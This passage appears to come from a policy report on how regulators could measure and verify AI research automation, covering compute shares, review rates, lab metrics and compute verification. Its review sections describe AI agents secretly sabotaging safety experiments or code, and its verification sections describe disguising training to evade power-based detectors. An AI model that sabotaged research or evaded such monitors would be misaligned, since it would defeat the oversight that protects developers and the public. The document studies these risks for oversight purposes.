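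In October, ARI followed the blueprint with a framework on how firms use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the framework as a way to give Washington a closer look at that work. The White House's Super Intelligence Force was then considering mandatory incident reporting, and has 120 days from 4 October to submit its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). By early December, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. That regulator could receive filings like those ARI proposes if Congress required them.

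### Compute share and researcher-equivalent hours

ARI wants the filings to be based on measures that an examiner can check against records. Its main example is the share of compute a developer allocates to autonomous work in each category. Developers have to estimate researcher-equivalent hours (the time human researchers would have needed for the work the AI did), so these hours could only supplement such measures.

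Even the compute share needs a rule for whether experiments launched by an agent count as autonomous. Suppose an agent uses 100 H100-hours to plan an experiment and write the code, then launches the experiment, which uses 10,000 H100-hours. The autonomous share is about 1% if only the compute used to run the agent counts, and 100% if the experiment counts too.

One kind of measure can also change while the other stays the same. For example, a developer might give 20% of its research compute to autonomous work in two consecutive quarters. In the first quarter, its agents complete 50,000 tasks that would each have taken a researcher two hours, or 100,000 researcher-equivalent hours in total. In the second, the developer reports 300,000 hours. The table gives three possible explanations for the increase, assuming that staff can review 10,000 results a quarter.

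| | Compute share | Compute for autonomous work (H100e) | Tasks completed | Hours per task | Results reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 20% | 20,000 | 50,000 | 2 | 20% |
| Second quarter, more efficient model | 20% | 20,000 | 150,000 | 2 | 7% |
| Second quarter, three times as many chips | 20% | 60,000 | 150,000 | 2 | 7% |
| Second quarter, more hours credited per task | 20% | 20,000 | 50,000 | 6 | 20% |

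The regulator can tell from the flat share that the developer has not changed its priorities, but not how much research the agents do. The tripled hours suggest that the agents do far more, but in the last row that depends on why the developer credits six hours per task. The agents may have taken on harder work, or the developer may have become more generous in its estimates.

The efficient model is probably the most important case for a regulator, and no measure of compute would reveal it. If the duty to report a material change depended on compute share alone, the developer wouldn't have to file. The regulator should therefore ask for the amount of compute, the number of tasks and the basis for the estimated hours, as well as the share. ARI's preference for auditable figures makes sense as protection against inflated estimates, but a regulator shouldn't ignore the estimates altogether.

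### Measuring human review

Each filing would also describe human review using a set test of meaningful oversight. Under this test, the developer would state whether people can and do step in before the AI's output becomes part of further research, and whether outputs arrive slowly enough for a supervisor to assess each action properly. It would also state whether the supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe, and whether the review procedures leave people in real control of decisions. Finally, the developer would report sampling rates, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined.

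Developers have to report the review rate and the test together. In the example above, ten full-time reviewers could spend about half an hour on each of 10,000 results in a 60-day quarter. If managers told them to sign off all 150,000 results, they would have less than two minutes for each. The developer could then report a review rate of 100%, although its reviews would have been better at a rate of 7%.

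Reviewers who check only a small share of results can still discover that something is wrong. Suppose 30 of the 150,000 results contain deliberate sabotage, and reviewers examine 10,000 at random. If they recognize every case they see, they will find only two on average, but they have about an 87% chance of finding at least one (1 − (14/15)³⁰). One case could be enough for the developer to stop the agents and look for more.

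Sabotage by AI agents may be hard to recognize. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents with goals of their own might falsify the results of safety experiments or slip bugs into code. They want developers to understand the safety-critical details of how their models are trained and tested, and to rely on AI to assess that evidence only if they have a compelling reason to trust the AI. By that standard, a developer should count reviews by people separately from reviews by other models. It should also give separate review rates for safety-critical code and for routine work such as charts, because a high overall rate could come mostly from easy checks.

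### What OpenAI publishes about its researchers

OpenAI has published some measures without being legally required to. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 6 September, claims that the company has built an "automated research intern". The term refers to a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements.

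One measure is the value of the tokens that researchers use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. By October, these figures had reached $2,400 and $23,000, according to the company's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026). "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. This measure is easy to check against usage records, but if OpenAI halved its prices, it would fall by half for the same work.

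Another measure is running time. In mid-August, the research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running, so an agent running continuously provides three a day. Unlike the digital workers in earlier estimates, this unit doesn't depend on how much work gets done. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as more than three days of "research output", but *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) correctly explains that it measures running time, not human-equivalent productivity.

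To convert this figure to finished work, a regulator would need to know the agents' speed and success rate, as with any count of running agents. If 40% of the work were usable, 3.1 agent-workdays would equal about 10 hours of a researcher's work if the agents worked at human speed, and about 30 if they worked three times as fast.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. The August figure was per human workday, so the two can't be compared directly. If researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per workday, or 2.6 times the August level. Without that conversion, use would seem to have not quite doubled since August. A reporting rule would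 have to specify the denominator.

### Success and intervention rates

OpenAI also estimates how often agents succeed, which comes closer to measuring useful work. It used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of its researchers' tasks and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

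OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A filing should include the number of unclear cases.

Success also varies by type of work. In the November update, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to run models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* uses broader categories and reports 69% for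 communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. For example, a team that split its tasks evenly between monitoring and writing code for running models would have an overall success rate of 52%. If it moved to 80% monitoring, the rate would rise to 68% with no improvement in the model. A regulator could remove this effect by asking for success rates by task category and weighting them by the same mix of tasks every quarter.

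OpenAI has already sorted its agents' tokens using a classification from Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output. This fits with researchers telling OpenAI that the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra came entirely from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Token counts would probably understate this kind of influence, since a useful suggestion can be one sentence long.

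OpenAI reports how often people had to step in. Over the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Interventions also affect ARI's compute share. If agents use 20% of a company's research compute, and half of that goes to tasks in which someone intervened, the company could report either 20% or 10% as autonomous, depending on whether one intervention disqualifies a task.

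The intervention rate doesn't replace a review rate, because a researcher may step in when the agent is stuck without checking the rest of its work. Interventions could also become rarer because agents improved or because people stopped paying attention. The September report omits the share of compute that goes to autonomous work and the share of outputs that people review, so OpenAI's disclosures don't yet include the two auditable measures that ARI names.

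A case at OpenAI shows why compute figures are worth having. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the following week, the compute allocated to Astra fell by 59.2% in the training and experiments OpenAI analysed, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%. A regulator who saw only the Astra figure would have thought research had slowed sharply, when teams had mostly moved to other models.

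### Anthropic's index and the speed of progress

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of its AI R&D that its Claude models "lead" while people supervise, a level of automation Anthropic calls AL4. In September 2026, the company reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

One weakness of this index as a regulatory measure is that it would rise if a newer model rated the same projects more generously, even though the research had not changed. To check for this, a regulator could have people rate a random sample of the work and apply the old rating model to new projects for comparison. The regulator would also need to know whether the index counts tasks or working time. If Claude led 26 of 100 tasks, but those took a tenth as long as the others on average, its share of working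 time would be about 3%.

Anthropic has also reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one platform. If they ran around the clock, that would be 90,000 agent-workdays a day in OpenAI's unit, but neither number measures how much research the agents led.

A 26% share doesn't mean research is 26% faster either. If that work no longer took any human time and everything else stayed the same, the remaining 74% would limit research to 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times its previous speed. AI also helps with work that people lead, so the actual speed could be higher.

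METR tried to estimate the gain directly through an investigation inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. A doubling would matter more to a regulator than any count of agents, but the wide range shows how hard the acceleration is to measure. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that could slow further progress, so it is missing from the published version.

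### When AI does most of the research

Most of these measures have no natural threshold at which a regulator should become more concerned. Clymer and colleagues propose one, which counts most of a developer's research and engineering as automated when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would. They mean this as a way to communicate, not as an automatic trigger for action.

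OpenAI's November survey similarly asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Taken literally, 40% puts OpenAI just short of the threshold of one half. But the answers are hypothetical, and losing colleagues for three months is easier to absorb than losing them permanently. If respondents also imagined falling back on older agents instead of having none, they would have understated how much they depend on AI. The survey suggests that OpenAI is close to the threshold but is too imprecise to show which side it is on.

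Clymer and colleagues also suggest tracking how much code agents write without help, whether they can do tasks that take people weeks, and how useful technical staff find them. They recommend that governments consider interviewing or surveying those staff. Surveys are cheap and can reveal changes that the company's metrics miss, but employees may have a financial interest in how advanced their company appears. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a breakdown of compute by use, which would provide harder evidence to compare with the staff's answers.

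### Objections to mandatory reporting

Developers could reasonably object that the filings would expose trade secrets, since how a company divides its compute between kinds of research reveals what it considers promising. ARI would keep the filings confidential, protect them with security measures suited to their sensitivity, and exempt proprietary information from freedom of information requests. Only the safety, evaluation and oversight category would require public summaries.

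That answers much of the objection, but it could leave legislators poorly informed. The government would otherwise publish only aggregated reports, and ARI expects the law to cover only a handful of developers. If it covered three, each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn the combined figures of the other two. The regulator might therefore have to make the totals so imprecise that Congress would learn very little from them. Confidential briefings for the relevant committees would be a better solution.

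The burden seems modest. A ten-person reporting team costing $3 million a year would add 3% to the training budget of the smallest covered developer, and much less to a leading developer's. OpenAI already collects many of the figures and says it and other companies should have to track their progress publicly. Fist, Khan and colleagues include government visibility into automated AI R&D in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, among steps they think are worth taking even if the risks never materialize. They are not certain that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so their support for reporting doesn't depend on wanting a slowdown.

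A duty to report could discourage a company from measuring its automation closely. The four-day deadline starts when the developer discovers a material change, so a developer that measured only once a quarter would have fewer changes to report. The quarterly filings limit how long this could delay disclosure. ARI would punish knowingly false statements and missing records, protect companies that correct honest mistakes, and never penalize a truthful disclosure by itself. But a filing could lead to an examination and stricter reporting duties. Companies would therefore still have some reason to choose the definition that makes automation look low, although they might prefer the one that makes it look high when talking to investors.

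The objection I find hardest to dismiss is that lawmakers could commit too early to the wrong measures of how far AI research is automated.

OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary. Agent running time at the company grew elevenfold in five months, which is less time than most regulators need to write a rule. In response, ARI proposes to put only broad categories in the statute, let the regulator choose the measures, and end the scheme after nine years unless Congress renews it.

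If measures changed often, a regulator couldn't tell whether a reported increase in automation was real or came from a new definition. When it replaces a measure, the regulator could require developers to report both the old and new versions for a year. If developers also had to keep the underlying records of compute, tasks and reviews, the regulator could recalculate figures for earlier quarters using the new definition.

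## How reported figures can be checked

Outsiders such as regulators can confirm a developer's chip count much more reliably than its count of digital workers, and the other reported quantities fall in between. No official scale exists, so the ranking below is a judgement based on the available evidence.

| Quantity | Outside evidence | What an outsider has to take on trust | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
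| Chips and power | Sales records, electricity meters, inspections | Which chips are running | High |
| Total computing use | Cloud providers' bills and usage data | Use of chips the company or its parent owns | Fairly high for rented chips |
| Division between purposes | Usage data, power sensors, internal accounts | Whose work the inference serves | Moderate |
| Model abilities | Repeat tests by outsiders | What internal versions can do | Moderate for released models, low for internal ones |
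| Worker-equivalents | Token counts, logs, samples of work | How much human work a token replaces | Low |

Chips are physical objects, and the companies that sell them and supply their electricity keep records for their own business. For quantities further down the list, fewer people outside the company see the evidence. Most of these later quantities also depend on earlier ones and on an extra assumption, so errors build up.

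### Chips and power

An overseer can compare a reported chip count with sales records, electricity use and what inspectors find on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates all three sources as usable now, although inspections take a lot of labour and can't cover a site continuously. A registry that follows each chip from the factory to its destruction would need more engineering but no fundamental research.

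Sales records include chips that are not yet working, partly because chip makers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, as Epoch AI points out. Official sales figures leave out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately for China.

### Total computing use

For rented chips, the best outside source is the company that rents them out. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that regulators use these compute providers as intermediaries, much as they rely on banks to keep records against money laundering. The paper argued that developers' own reports may be unreliable because developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. Providers already collect billing and technical data that show how much compute a customer used, and probably whether it was used for large-scale training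 or inference. They don't need to see the customer's code or data for this.

A bill is also better evidence than a report written for a regulator, because the customer would dispute an overcharge and the provider would lose money on an undercharge.

OpenAI rents computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, so a few providers' records would cover most of each developer's use. Checking figures against provider records is a weaker method for Google DeepMind, because its provider is its parent company. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover internal computing, but no independent customer could dispute an internal bill.

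Electricity meters can help check the reported use of chips a company owns, but their readings put only a loose upper limit on total use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work an operator could run without using more energy than its declared work could explain. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. The operator controls all three, so it can run the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for other work.

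Measurements of Nvidia A100 chips suggest that a meter could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. This is a cautious upper bound, but one possible schedule would hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. For a cluster that could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month, the upper bound would allow 1.16 × 10²⁵ hidden operations, enough to train a model above the European threshold in secret. The bound falls to 0.059 under the strictest conditions, which include letting the inspector re-run the declared work. The method assumes that the declared work ran, so it wouldn't expose a company that claimed more work than it did.

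*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, in which an operator keeps a registry of what its chips did and shows that the chip-hours unaccounted for are too few for a violation. Suppose 10,000 H100s have 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and inspectors can confirm how 7 million of them were used. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, the chips could perform only about 3 × 10²³ operations in the remaining 200,000 chip-hours, far below the European threshold.

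*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private version, in which special hardware issues a receipt for each workload without revealing the workload's details. The receipts have to add up to the data centre's full capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says this hardware still needs research. It cites an estimate that metering built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to come into widespread use.

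### Training, inference and internal use

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount of compute developers have and its allocation to training or inference among the properties that outsiders can verify now or in the near future. The four routes it names are audits by people, records that are hard to falsify, checks built into hardware, and protection for whistleblowers.

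The brief gives no error rates, and it says audits require some access and trust. Its optimistic conclusions therefore apply best to a company that cooperates with its regulator. Rival states might need hardware checks, for which the brief reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It recommends starting with other techniques, such as cryptographic audit trails and self-reporting.

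More recent research has tested sensors outside the chip, where the operator's software can't alter the readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 and used it to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting training from a whole site's power use. Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, which produces a rhythm in the power use. The method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of those runs over a full day. In small-scale training, the disguise required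 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. The power data came from a simulation, so the method still needs to be tested at a real site.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a detector only to recordings of a GPU's supply current during declared work, so that any other work would set off an alarm. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But an operator could defeat it by training while the recordings were being made. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold hid one kind of disguised training, without any sign that the detector had failed. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and test the detector with similarly disguised training. The experiment used one GPU and one small model,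 and an alarm shows only that the GPU did undeclared work, which might have an innocent explanation.

These sensors distinguish training from inference, but their readings would probably be much the same whether the inference is for customers or for the developer's own research agents. To separate those two uses, an auditor would need the developer's account records, which the auditor could compare with payments from customers.

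### Repeat tests and embedded evaluators

A public institute can check a model's reported ability by testing the same version with the same tools and run-time budget. Suppose a company reports a score of 65% on 200 tasks and the institute gets 58% on 200 similar ones. Chance alone would produce a gap of no more than about 9.5 points in 19 out of 20 such comparisons, so these results are compatible, but a score of 45% would need an explanation.

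Anyone with an account can repeat some tests on a released model, so its abilities may be easier to check than how its developer divides compute. Testing an internal model requires the developer's permission. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers and has no legal right to require this.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says security features in recent chips already let a developer and a tester run an agreed test without the tester seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions, though a state might be able to break this protection. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, these features don't yet work across several AI chips at once, which would rule out testing models this way if they are too large for a single chip.

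Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model shortly before release is too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer uses the model internally. Embedded evaluators work inside the company instead. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

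Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish some commercially sensitive information, such as details of compute and training, and is giving evaluators deep access instead. Evaluators could therefore check figures that the public never sees. But METR's task is to assess risk rather than audit a compute total, and model architecture and customer data remain off limits. If "architecture" includes the number of active weights, METR couldn't confirm how many tokens the chips can produce.

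OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) considers the assessors credible but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

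Apollo's six evaluators will have four months and will be allowed to publish the limits of their work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Publishing those limits is valuable because a reassuring result means little if the evaluators couldn't see the relevant systems. Evaluators also need enough time. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

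### Staff disclosures

Employees can reveal what bills and sensors don't show, such as a cluster labelled "customer service" that actually runs research agents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among six largely independent ways to check AI compute. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but how well they work is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Methods that use chips or sensors will probably remain evadable until research advances substantially.

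Staff also have to feel safe speaking. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would make staff disclosures a less dependable source, even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals.

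### Worker-equivalents

An auditor with full access could confirm a developer's token count, its agents' running time and the arithmetic that converts them into a number of digital workers, but not how many tokens equal a working day. ARI would accept a self-estimate of this kind only alongside auditable measures. A regulator can get a better estimate by setting the tasks itself and having people redo a random sample, but it still can't confirm the count.

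### Reasons to report high or low

A developer close to a threshold might understate its compute to avoid a duty, and then overstate it to impress investors. An agency in a budget dispute could also lean either way. It might understate what its AI can do to get more money, or overstate it to protect a contract from cuts. (These are general incentives, not findings about particular organizations.)

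A company can overstate or understate its capacity without giving a false number. The company in the earlier example, with 1 million H100e delivered and 760,000 working, could truthfully give investors the first figure and its regulator the second. An overseer should therefore collect the figures a company gives different audiences and ask it to explain the differences. Limits on power and chip deliveries are the best check on a figure that seems too high, while providers' bills and staff are more likely to expose one that is too low.

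### When owner and renter both report

Suppose a cloud company owns 1 million H100e and rents 600,000 to a developer, which rents 100,000 of those to a start-up. If each company reports everything it owns or rents, the total is 1.7 million, although only 1 million exist. Epoch AI notes a real chain of this kind, in which Microsoft obtains some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers.

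A regulator can avoid double counting by adding up only what each company owns, or only what each keeps for its own use (400,000, 500,000 and 100,000 here). Epoch AI's ownership estimates assign rented chips to the cloud company, so adding its separate estimates of what developers use would count many chips twice. Tokens can also be counted twice, because large cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and both the cloud company and the developer could report the same output.

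A regulator can also cross-check reports that name the other party to each rental. If a cloud company reports renting 600,000 H100e to a developer and the developer reports renting 450,000 from it, the regulator knows which contract to ask for.

### Reconciling a report with an outside estimate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an independent analyst estimates that each of two companies controlled 700,000 to 1.4 million H100e at the end of the year (a 90% interval). Both companies report 520,000 in use. The analyst counts every chip delivered for a company, including those it later rented out, so the regulator first has to put the reports on the same basis as the estimates.

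| H100e | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in use | 520,000 | 520,000 |
| Delivered but not yet running | 150,000 | 30,000 |
| Rented out to others | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Comparable total | 730,000 | 560,000 |

Company A's total now lies within the range. The regulator should ask for delivery and rental records to support the two adjustments, but the remaining gap is no reason for suspicion.

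Company B's total is 20% below the bottom of the analyst's range. That is a reason to ask Company B about the gap, but it doesn't prove the report is false. Even if the analyst's model is right, about one honest company in twenty would fall below its range. With five honest companies and independent errors, there is a 41% chance that at least one would fall above or below its range. If every company's figure is low, the analyst may have overestimated total chip sales. If the other companies' figures fall within their ranges, B's report looks more doubtful.

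The regulator then asks B's cloud providers for their records. The providers billed B for 1.9 billion H100e-hours in the last quarter, which had 2,208 hours, so B had an average of about 860,000 H100e. That is 300,000 more than its comparable total, a gap far too large to be an ordinary billing error. If B was growing, its year-end total should have been even higher than that average. The gap deserves a formal inquiry, starting with the contracts and the definition of "in use".

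Company A may need a closer look too. If a legal duty applied above 750,000 H100e, A's reported 730,000 would be just under the limit, but the analyst's range would extend well above it. The estimate is consistent with A's report but can't establish whether the duty applies, so the regulator would need A's bills as well.

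## What is lost when an inventory becomes a few numbers

A regulator can resolve every disagreement about chips and bills and still misjudge what a developer could do. Its report to a legislature has to be short, so the regulator will probably reduce thousands of records to one or two headline figures. Two developers with the same figures can pose quite different problems.

### Two developers with the same headline

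The report below covers two fictional developers, Alder and Birch, and all its numbers are invented. Each company uses 100,000 H100e for inference and processes 8.5 trillion tokens a day. If one digital worker uses 8.5 million tokens per working day, each company has capacity for 1 million digital workers. This figure counts all attempted work, including failures.

| Line of the report | Alder | Birch |
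|---|---|---|
| Capacity on 1 December 2026 | 1 million digital workers | 1 million digital workers |
| Largest share one person can direct without approval | 1% | 60% |
| Success rate on tasks that take a person eight hours | 60% | 40% |
| The same rate by field | Office work 80%, software 70%, cybersecurity 30% | Office work 10%, software 40%, cybersecurity 70% |
| Safeguards against misuse | On for every account | Off for the chief executive, who directs the 60% |
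| Computing power that could move from training to inference within a week | 25,000 H100e | 400,000 H100e |

The companies aren't interchangeable, although the first line alone would suggest they are. If both gave their agents only eight-hour tasks, spread evenly over the three fields, Alder would complete 600,000 working days of correct work each day and Birch 400,000. If both switched entirely to cybersecurity, Alder would complete 300,000 and Birch 700,000. The success rates by field would therefore be the most useful extra line for an agency choosing a supplier.

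A legislature worried about exclusive access would learn more from the line on control. Birch's chief executive can direct 600,000 digital workers with the safeguards off, while nobody at Alder can direct more than 10,000. The gap would grow if both companies moved their available training chips to inference. Assuming the extra chips were equally productive, Birch could then run 5 million digital workers and Alder 1.25 million. If the share that one person can direct stayed the same at each company, one person could direct 3 million at Birch and at most 12,500 at Alder, a 240-fold difference.

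If the report had room for only one more line, "the most digital workers one person could direct within a week" would be a good choice because it combines control with reserve capacity. But a reader still wouldn't know that Birch fails at nine out of ten long office tasks.

### What the headline leaves out

Another figure can restore some of the lost information, but some of it needs a written account.

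| What is lost | Figure that would restore it | What still needs a written account |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of control | Largest share one person can direct | Who can change permissions, and who could stop them |
| Unevenness across fields | Success rate in each field | Important fields that nobody has tested |
| Reliability | Success rate at a stated task length, and share of tasks solved on every attempt | Little, if the report defines success |
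| Speed | Hours per task, or tokens per second for each agent | Little |
| Reserve capacity | Capacity after one week of redirection | Contracts, technical obstacles and what the company would have to stop |
| Shared faults among copies | Share of the work done by the most-used model | Known faults, and how the company would detect and stop a new one |

A figure for how much someone controls can be accurate and still mislead. For example, an Alder administrator who directs 1% of the agents might also be able to raise that limit to 100%. The report would have to explain who approves such a change and whether anyone else gets an alert.

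Unevenness would matter less if a developer could send each task to a suitable model. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that different models lead on different tasks, and that simple routing between them matches the best available result on each. A company with only one model can't do this, and routing doesn't help with a task that every model fails.

Reliability depends on how failures are distributed as well as how common they are. An agent with a 90% success rate might always fail the same tenth of its tasks, in which case an agency could assign those tasks to people. Another agent with the same rate might fail each task one time in ten, which would give it only a 12% chance of completing a given task 20 times in a row. The agency would have to check everything that agent did.

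Which model is the best value depends on how success is measured. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test in which models attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at 12.7 cents, but third by cost per task solved all 20 times. GPT-6 Astra was eighth by the first measure and second by the other.

Longer tasks make the differences much larger. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of extended work on a computer's command line, the cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra. The total costs imply that Astra solved about 36 tasks and hy4 about 15, so hy4 couldn't simply replace Astra. Across all models, 51% of spending went to the third hour of work, which produced only 21% of the solutions. Most of the money went to tasks that the models never solved.

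The usual estimates of digital workers leave out speed, as Epoch AI acknowledges about its own. If a project has 100 steps that must happen in order and each take an agent an hour, a million agents can't finish it sooner than one. An agent three times as fast could finish in about 33 hours. In a July 2026 report, Epoch AI argued that progress could be limited even with millions of virtual researchers, because someone has to divide their work, coordinate it and put it back together. One way to include speed is to count only agents that are fast enough, as Artificial Analysis does in its benchmark.

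A company's estimate of its reserve capacity is more credible if the company has moved chips on that scale before. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 showed that a developer can redirect a large share of its research compute within a week. Moving chips to inference could take longer if the company had to prepare the model for different hardware, or cost more if the move interrupted a training run. A regulator could ask when the company last made such a move, how long it took and what work it interrupted.

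Of the information lost, shared faults are the hardest to express as a number. Suppose an agency uses agents to decide 100,000 benefit claims a day, with an average error rate of 1%. If the errors were independent, the agency would make about 1,000 mistakes a day, and almost never more than 1,100. But if every agent were a copy of one model with the same rare fault, the agency could have the same average error rate by making no mistakes for 99 days and then getting all 100,000 claims wrong on the hundredth.

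Real agents would fall between these extremes. A second copy checking the first would catch random slips but would probably miss a misunderstanding that both copies share. The report could state what share of decisions depends on one model and whether a different model or a person checks them, but not how many faults remain undiscovered.

### How uncertainty multiplies

A headline figure is usually the product of several uncertain factors, such as utilization, operations per token and tokens per working day. Suppose there are three, and each could be three times too high or too low. If all three errors pushed the result in the same direction, it would be wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. With a headline figure of 1 million, the true value could be anywhere from about 37,000 to 27 million.

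That is the worst case. If the errors are independent, some of them will usually cancel out, and the combined uncertainty is

exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 3)²)) = 3^√3 ≈ 6.7

The range becomes 150,000 to 6.7 million. This is a 90% interval, calculated by assuming that each threefold range is also a 90% interval, that the errors are lognormal (so three times too high is as likely as three times too low), and that errors in different factors are independent.

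| Assumption about the errors | Factor either way | Range around 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.7 | 150,000 to 6.7 million |
| Partly linked (correlation of 0.5 between logarithms) | 14.7 | 68,000 to 14.7 million |
| All in the same direction | 27 | 37,000 to 27 million |

If the errors are independent, the true value would fall outside the worst-case range, found by multiplying all the low ends and all the high ends, only about once in 230 cases. An analyst who called that range a 90% interval would be far too cautious. But independence is often doubtful. For example, an analyst who took both utilization and tokens per task from a vendor's best results would probably be too optimistic about both.

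The worst-case range, whose top is 729 times its bottom, is about as wide as Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's digital workers.

A regulator should concentrate on the most uncertain factor. Suppose one factor is uncertain by 10 times either way and the other two by 1.5 times. If the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by 10.7 times. Measuring one of the better-known factors exactly would reduce that only to 10.4 times, while measuring the most uncertain one exactly would reduce it to 1.8 times. For digital workers, the most uncertain factor is usually the number of tokens per working day, so inspecting the chips again would barely narrow the range.

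### How conversion factors age

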